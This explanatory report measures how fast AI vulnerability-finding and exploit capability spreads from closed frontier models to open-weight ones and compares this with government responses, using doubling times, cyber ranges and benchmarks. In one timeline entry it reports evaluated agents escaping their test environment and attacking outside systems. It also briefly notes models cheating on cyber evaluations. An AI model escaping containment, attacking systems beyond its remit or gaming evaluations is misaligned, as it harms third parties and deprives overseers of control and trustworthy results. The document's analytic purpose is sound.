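# How fast AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities spreads, and how fast governments respond

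## Software vulnerabilities, AI models that find them and the two speeds compared

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do something its owner did not permit, such as reveal private files or run a stranger's commands. For decades, finding these flaws depended on scarce experts and on automatic tools whose results the experts had to sort. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have since taken on a growing share of this work. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on about 53,000 sources, concludes that by October 2025 AI systems had found, confirmed and repaired flaws in real software without human help.

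Attackers and defenders can both use AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities, so it matters who has it. Two speeds affect this: how fast the ability spreads from the few companies with the strongest models to anyone who wants to download a model, and how fast governments warn, test, restrict and legislate. Comparing them requires some terms from computer security and AI.

### The life of one flaw

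Suppose thousands of programs include a free software library that opens picture files. In 2014, one of the library's developers writes code that sets aside memory for a 64-character caption but forgets to check the caption's actual length. A longer caption overwrites neighbouring memory. This usually just crashes the program, but an attacker can choose the extra characters so that the computer runs commands hidden in the picture. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the doctored picture is an exploit, meaning a working input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public international list of disclosed vulnerabilities, a flaw should have some security impact to count as a vulnerability, so a bug that only printed the caption in the wrong place would not qualify.

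The missing check goes unnoticed for twelve years, until a researcher finds it on 1 March 2026. The flaw is then a zero-day, a vulnerability with no public fix. (Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, instead defines a zero-day as a flaw unknown to the software's developers, so by that definition it stops being one once they hear of it.) The researcher writes privately to the library's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, as Lbath and colleagues describe it, the finder gives the maintainers a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the details become public. Meanwhile, an organisation authorised by the CVE Program, often the software's own supplier, reserves an identifier for the flaw.

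On 20 March the maintainers finish a patch, a change to the code that adds the missing check, and put it in their public repository. The flaw is now an N-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed or fixed but is still present on machines that nobody has updated. Users cannot install the new version yet, but anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. On 8 April the maintainers release the new version, and the flaw's entry in the public list, called a CVE record, is published with it. Then the developers of every program that includes the library have to ship their own update, and their users have to install it.

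The patch gap is the period when a fix is public but many machines still lack it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 19 days between the public fix and the release for the Firefox patches it covers. It also reports that Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates, typically needs seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. These cases are quick compared with large organisations, where a patch for ordinary client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft issued the relevant patch.

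A count of CVE records includes only disclosed vulnerabilities. It leaves out flaws that nobody has found and flaws that their finders have kept secret.

### Discovering, validating, exploiting and patching

News reports tend to use "hacking with AI" for four different tasks. Discovering a flaw means finding a weakness in the code without any hint about where it is. Validating means confirming or rejecting a suspected flaw, usually with a proof of concept, which for the picture library is a file that crashes the program every time. Exploiting means using the flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine. Patching means removing the cause of the crash without stopping the library from opening any picture it could open before. A patch can pass all the available tests and still leave the cause in place. The first three tasks are useful to both attackers and defenders,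 while patching mostly helps defenders.

A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities and poor at exploiting them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 bug reports for Firefox, all of them genuine. The same model turned flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners under a scheme called Project Glasswing, succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. It also found a flaw in software that runs virtual machines but could not build a working exploit for it. These are the developer's own figures, and they concern memory errors, for which an automatic checker can tell real bugs from false ones. Validation is harder where no such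 checker exists.

Researchers also draw the boundaries between these tasks differently. Lbath and colleagues count a working exploit as a form of validation and treat checking a patch as a separate task. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, awarded points according to how much of a developer's time each result would save. *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), lists 3 to 6 points for a patch, 1 or 2 for an input that proves the flaw, and at most 1 for correctly judging someone else's alert. A crash was enough to prove a flaw, so a high score is evidence about discovery and repair but only weak evidence about attack.

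### What language models add to the older tools

Before language models, static analysers and fuzzers did much of the searching. A static analyser examines code without running it and looks for patterns that may indicate a flaw. In the picture library, it might flag every place where the code copies text without first checking its length, even where this is harmless. A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. Only a tiny fraction of the inputs cause a crash, according to the testing guidelines of the US standards agency NIST, but running the program raises few false alarms. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), a paper on a model specialised in finding flaws, attributes static analysers' false alarms to overcautious analysis and the flaws they miss to fixed rules. Fuzzers change their inputs at random, so they rarely reach code that runs only when several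 conditions hold at once. If the library reads captions only in files with a rare combination of settings, a fuzzer may never reach that code.

Full automation also predates language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), written by the winners of the later contest, describes how systems in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, built on techniques like fuzzing, detected, exploited and patched flaws by themselves. The programs they worked on were simplified and ran on an artificial computer design.

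Language models add the ability to form a hypothesis about a flaw in code and then test it. Google Project Zero (2024) describes an early case, in which Google's Big Sleep agent (an agent is a model that plans and runs a task itself) was given recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked to look for related flaws that remained. The agent read one change, identified a possible fault in how SQLite handles certain search conditions, and ran a test in a debugger. The test failed because it needed a missing module, so the agent searched the source code for a built-in substitute and then produced a short query that crashed the program. The crash occurred because SQLite uses the column number −1 as a special marker for the row's identifier, and one function treated it as an ordinary position. Google's engineers then ran a fuzzer on the same program for 150 CPU-hours without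 finding the flaw.

That was a modest result, and the team thought a fuzzer made for the target would probably do at least as well. By April 2026, it was hard to maintain that fuzzers could match the models. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a video library and one of the most heavily fuzzed programs. The flaw appears only when a single frame contains 65,536 slices, while real video uses a handful. Fuzzers remain useful, however. Five of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge combined fuzzing with language models that looked for flaws, and in these systems inputs written by a model often gave the fuzzer a better place to start.

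### Who can use a system

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks the results. The harness that Carlini and colleagues used placed the target program and its source code in a sealed container without internet access. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated, with a prompt that essentially asked them to find a vulnerability. Each copy read the code, ran the program, and returned either nothing or a report with a proof. A final copy received each report and judged whether the bug was real and worth attention. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. Anthropic describes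 this way of working as typical of the model's finds. Unattended discovery means finding real vulnerabilities in a given target this way, with no human intervention between the first prompt and the delivered result. It corresponds to level A4 on the autonomy scale that Lbath and colleagues use.

Who can use an AI model to find vulnerabilities depends first on whether the model's weights are public. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and everyone else uses it through the developer's service. Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model. The most capable models at any given time, which the industry calls frontier models, have so far been closed.

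Lbath and colleagues sort AI systems into four tiers by who has access: the developer only, selected partners, anyone who signs up, and anyone who downloads. They assign the tier to the whole system, including the harness, so a public model inside a private harness counts as private. This is sensible, since few people could repeat the result without the harness, but it also means that a capability can be within the public's reach for some time before anyone builds a public harness for it.

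The last tier is the only one that nobody can reverse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, because copies circulate on private machines and their owners can strip out any safeguards the developer trained in. Open weights also have benefits, including privacy and low cost, and AISI uses them in its own safety research.

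### Eight events, 2024 to 2026

Most of these dates come from Lbath and colleagues. The June 2026 entry is based on Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

- October 2024: Google's Big Sleep agent finds an exploitable flaw in SQLite, and the developers fix it on the day they hear of it.
- June 2025: An agent from the security company XBOW provides the earliest evidence of unattended discovery in real software.
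- August 2025: Seven autonomous systems compete in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners.
- April 2026: An agent on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 finds flaws that the Chrome team confirms, the first unattended discovery with open weights.
- 12 June 2026: The US government orders Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two newer models, and Anthropic disables both for all customers.
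- July 2026: Agents under evaluation at OpenAI escape their test environment and attack outside systems, including those of the model-sharing company Hugging Face.
- August 2026: The Chinese developer Z.ai releases GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that comes close to Mythos Preview on a test of browser exploits.

### Diffusion lag and response lag

This report measures both speeds as lags, calculated as the date of the later event minus the date of the first event. The diffusion lag is the time from the first system with a capability to the first system with the same capability at a wider access tier. The response lag is the time from a stated trigger event to a stated government action.

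diffusion lag = date of first system at the wider tier − date of first system with the capability

response lag = date of government action − date of trigger event

Lbath and colleagues measure a lag of 9.9 months for unattended discovery, from XBOW's agent in June 2025 to the Kimi agent in April 2026. But XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, so its agent arguably does not count as unattended. Without XBOW, the first system dates from August 2025 and the lag is about 8 months. Lbath and colleagues regard such figures as upper bounds, because an open-weight model may have had the ability well before someone documented its use on real software. "Upper bound" is perhaps a little strong, because if the first system was also documented late, the true lag could be longer.

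The response lag depends even more on which events mark its start and end. A public warning and a binding law may follow the same incident years apart, so a figure for the lag means very little without a stated trigger and government action.

The preparation window, the time between a capability's first restricted use and its free availability, also matters to defenders. AISI calls it preparation time, when defenders who already have access to the strongest closed systems can repair their software before the same capability circulates without safeguards. While only the developer has the system, this time does little for anyone else's software unless the developer uses the system to look for bugs in it.

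Suppose a capability appears in January, an open-weight model has it by November, and a law on who may use such models takes effect the following March. Counted from January, the diffusion lag is 10 months and the response lag is 14. The law comes four months too late to limit who has the capability, because it cannot recall copies of the model that people already have. It can still punish misuse and set conditions for the next model.

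When both lags start from the same event, the starting date drops out:

diffusion lag − response lag = date of free availability − date of the rule

A positive result means that the rule came first. If both lags start when a capability first appeared, disagreement about that date does not change the result. This helps because the date is often the hardest to establish. The lags are not directly comparable if they start from different events. For example, a government may react only to a public incident, months after a laboratory first had the capability. A response lag of three months from the incident can then look fast next to a diffusion lag of ten months, but the months before the incident need to be added to the response lag before the two are compared.

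The comparison applies to rules about access to AI models. A rule that makes companies install patches sooner is still useful after a model's weights are publicly available, because the patches remove flaws that a downloaded model could find.

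## How fast the strongest models are improving at cyber tasks

The significance of a ten-month lag depends on how much the strongest models improve in that time. The usual measure is the cyber time horizon, which is the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method for software engineering. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) then applied it to hacking.

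### From timed tasks to a doubling time

The method starts with a set of tasks and the time a skilled person would need for each. AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained exercises in which the solver breaks into a target system and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag. A program can mark the answers because a flag is either right or wrong. According to AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

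Each model then attempts every task several times, usually five for recent models, and the researchers plot its success rate against the human time. Models mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, fits the results reasonably well. In its simplest form it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls off. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The model then has a 92% chance at a ten-minute task and a 17% chance at a ten-hour task, and its success rate drops to 80% at 30 minutes. The same results therefore give a horizon of two hours at 50% reliability and half an hour at 80%, so comparing one study's 50% figure with another's 80% figure is a mistake.

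AISI mostly reports the 80% figure. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, it was 16 minutes. That number applies only to tasks like AISI's own, and only when the model may use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

Finally, the researchers take the models that were the most capable when they came out, plot their horizons against their release dates, and fit an exponential curve:

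H = H₀ × 2^(m / D)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then and D is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 8 months, the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year, because 2^(12/8) is about 2.8; with 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold. A 16-minute horizon would reach 45 minutes after one year and about two hours after two years at the slower rate, or 94 minutes and about nine hours at the faster rate. AISI describes the exponential as an imperfect model of past results and does not offer it as a forecast.

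### Estimates of the doubling time

Peters tested models from the previous five years on five existing sets of tasks, which took experts between half a second and 25 hours. The models' 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months, and it was only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. The study was rough, and Peters later acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that each model had attempted each task only once.

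AISI's estimate in November 2025 was slower, 8 months at both 50% and 80% reliability. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published it in December in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which also reported that models succeeded on around 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9% in 2023. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That figure is based on few models, but AISI found that leaving out any one of them kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months over the same period.

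The choice of period can affect the estimated doubling time as much as the choice of tasks. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 offensive security tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. The time horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. Lyptus's fitted doubling time is 9.8 months for the whole period and 5.7 months for models since 2024. The shorter period is the better guide to the present rate because the longer one includes the slow early years. The 5.7-month figure is also close to what Peters and AISI found with different tasks, which makes a recent doubling time of around five months fairly credible, at least up to the beginning of 2026.

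Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived in April 2026, and both were far above AISI's 8-month and 4.7-month trends. It is difficult to say how far above, because the tasks had become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Estimating where a model's success starts to fall off requires some failures, and there were almost none. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

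*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and compared each new model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index includes newer tests on which the models could still improve, so it supports AISI's finding without sharing its main weakness, although it also includes some of AISI's own tests.

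### How token budgets change the result

A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was close to solving it. Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex two million tokens per task and measured a horizon of 3.1 hours. When the same model had ten million tokens, its horizon was 10.5 hours.

Long tasks suffer most from a limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, compared the cheapest successful attempt at each task with the time a person would need, and found that the tokens required grow roughly in proportion to the human time. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the tasks that determine the horizon of a strong model. At the frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. (Fourteen hours is longer than any task AISI listed in May,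 so it probably involves some extrapolation.)

The token limit also distorts the trend, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly led to more failure. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular in March 2026, dates the change to about November 2025. From then on, models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As a result, the trend for models released in the year to mid-2026 is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A slope 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months, for example, to 2.9 months.

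The right token budget depends on the question. A fixed, low limit allows comparison with older models and shows what people with little money can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out that results at high budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and they recommend that evaluators publish the whole curve of performance against tokens. But in AISI's March tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only around $10 on average and never more than $60. Almost any criminal group could pay that, so the high-budget figures seem more realistic for judging danger.

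Some errors could overstate models' abilities. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and any cheating that evaluators miss would inflate a score. Progress is also uneven, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for models, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

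### Simulated company networks

A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The best known is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network, from the first survey to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model that AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A third range, "Zero Energy", followed later in 2026.

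The first results on "The Last Ones" below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May results come from AISI's post on doubling times. The run counts for "Zero Energy" come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its development.

| Published | Model | Network | Runs that reached the goal |
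|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | Cooling Tower | none |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
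| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The two Mythos Preview checkpoints completed "The Last Ones" in three and six of ten runs. With so few runs, three completions are compatible with a true success rate between 7% and 65%, and six with one between 26% and 88%, so the gap between the checkpoints may be smaller than it looks. The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of full completions. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22. On "Cooling Tower", that checkpoint got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

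"The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" are also easy targets, because nobody defends them and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

AISI built "Zero Energy" to answer this objection, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic security software. Unlike the earlier networks, it has no planted route to the goal. AISI tells the model only to obtain the research administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an intruder can reuse. AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would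 succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved AISI's Zero Energy range with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure reported in headlines. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

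The test had faults. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. The security software ran automatically, but no security team watched the network or responded to alarms. It is therefore doubtful that the two models would do as well on the network as AISI designed it, and nobody yet knows how they would do against competent defenders. These faults do not easily explain the difference between generations, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration will slow. Success on one network is not enough to calculate a doubling time, but it makes it much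 less plausible that April's models were a one-off jump.

### Breaking in and finding flaws

Most of these tests measure a model's skill at getting into a system more than its skill at finding vulnerabilities. In June 2026 Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advance in finding flaws was uncertain. Every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was already too easy to separate the best models. Mythos Preview found many real flaws, but Anthropic also funded an unusual amount of searching, with up to $100 million in credits for its partners. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if the search had been funded equally.

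The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over its code before they received Mythos Preview's results, which were one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that the new model went deeper than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs, so there may have been little left to find.

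The hardest tasks in Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* test discovery more directly, because they require a model both to find vulnerabilities and to develop exploits for them. The success rate on these tasks was near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Some of that rise may be due to better harnesses (the software around the models), which Irregular changed between measurements.

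A newer set of tests, FrontierCyber, asks models to find zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the levels are at best a loose guide to what models find difficult. Still, success rates at least doubled at every level below the top one. This is probably the best evidence that the gains of 2026 extend to finding flaws as well as exploiting them. However, a model that could break into AISI's hardest network still failed on the most difficult targets.

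### The lag between closed developers

Several companies build frontier models, so one company's restraint can keep a capability out of circulation only until another company catches up. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 30 April, 23 days later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. (AISI's May post gives GPT-5.5 3 of 10.) GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

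That comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners received a stronger version, which later completed "Cooling Tower". On Epoch AI's index, that version was about four months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5, though their confidence intervals overlap.

CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios from Irregular, allows a stricter comparison, because Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores from different developers are comparable. The stronger Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, and its successor Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, completed 36.7%. Irregular measured an average of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra by 28 September, so OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic's April model on this benchmark in less than six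 months. Six months was the bottom of the range Anthropic had expected. A company that holds back a model can therefore count on a few months at most before a competitor faces the same choice.

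## How far open-weight models trail on standard tests

Open-weight models have been catching up with the strongest closed ones. Researchers mostly use standard tests to estimate how long this takes, because they can give every model the same tasks soon after its release.

### Matching an open-weight model to an older closed one

Researchers score the open-weight model on a set of tasks, find the earliest closed model with the same score, and subtract the release dates.

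Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, scores 150. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scores 149.9 and came out on 7 April 2026, eight months after GPT-5.

The gap in score is a separate measurement that compares the open-weight model with the best closed models on the same day. GLM-5.1 was about 8 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out a month earlier and has 157.7 points.

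The gap in score between closed and open-weight models can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. If closed models gain 2 points a month and the best open-weight model is four months behind, it trails by 8 points. If closed models speed up to 4 points a month and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 16 points. Defenders need the lag in months to estimate how long they have to prepare, but the gap in score is a better guide to how much stronger their closed model is than anything an attacker can download.

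Matching an open-weight model to a closed one is also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1 points. Taken at face value, the matching closed model could date from any time between the summer of 2025 and March 2026. Some of the error probably affects all models in the same way, so the true uncertainty should be smaller. A single model's lag can also differ a lot from the average lag, which Epoch put at four months, or 8 points, for the leading open-weight models since January 2026. Closed models arrive every few months, so an open-weight model usually falls between two of them, and the choice of which to count from can change the lag considerably.

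### AISI's comparison of July 2026

AISI used this method on 70 cyber tasks, which covered finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code), web attacks and cryptography. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

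GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. The match held at all four levels of difficulty, although eight expert tasks are too few to reveal a modest difference at the hardest level. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also from a Chinese developer, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. A low token limit could have held back the stronger models and made the lag look too short, but AISI found the same matches when it ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each.

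The lag was longer on simulated networks. AISI gave each model ten runs at "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for one step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks.

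AISI sums up its findings as a lag of 4 to 7 months. This fits GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on long attacks. It got less far on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models at cyber tasks.

In earlier internal tests, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. It cautioned that the new results did not show whether open-weight developers could repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

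### CAISI's scale and its three assessments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, ran its own tests of GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of the same closed model, Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of four months. In general ability, GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it.

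CAISI places models on a single scale with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is at the same time. This lets researchers compare models that did not all take the same tests. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. The simplest formula with this property, which chess ratings also use, is

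P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a) / 400))

where P is the chance of success, a is the model's ability and d is the difficulty of the task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If ability equals difficulty, the odds are 1 and the chance is 50%. An extra 100 points multiply the odds by 10^(100/400), or about 1.78, which lifts the chance from 50% to about 64%. The same 100 points lift a 90% chance only to 94%. Doubling the odds takes about 120 points.

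The cyber part of the scale uses two older benchmarks and two newer ones, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements per flaw, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code. Since the patch reveals where the flaw is, ExploitBench tests a model's ability to exploit flaws but not to find them. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

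| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Open-weight models look further behind on these scores than a four-month lag suggests. By the time GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for two months, and it scored more than two and a half times as high on ExploitBench. The ranking of the closed models depends on the benchmark, since GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive but clearly lost to it on ExploitBench.

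The joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) evaluation of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's position on the scale comes from the 41 ExploitBench tasks alone, so its confidence interval is wider than for other models. It scored 32% but could not run code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. The same evaluation gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. CAISI's own report from the same month gave it 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9, so details of the set-up may matter more than the error bars suggest.

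The two institutes did not state a lag in months for Kimi K3, but results on "The Last Ones" suggest it was roughly three to five months behind, if the tests are comparable. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed one run in ten. Opus 4.6, a February model, had averaged 16 steps, and the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, an April model, had averaged 22. GLM-5.2 averaged only 11.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). CAISI placed it about four months behind the US frontier (Lbath and colleagues). GLM-5.2 had trailed by the same amount, but GLM-5.3 was being compared with much stronger models, because the leading closed models four months earlier were Mythos Preview and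 GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's comparison agrees with this. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. With that many attempts, GLM-5.3's true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 16%, so the test cannot distinguish the two models. AISI had been unsure whether open-weight developers could repeat the April jump. Z.ai seems to have done so in about four months, at least for building exploits.

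### Estimates from pooled benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag for GLM-5.3 on its cyber index. In a result dated 16 October 2026, the model scored where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI notes that most of the benchmarks in the index measure how well a model builds exploits.

Lyptus Research compared time horizons on its 291 offensive tasks and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, The Decoder reports. Lyptus also found that time horizons have doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open-weight models could complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

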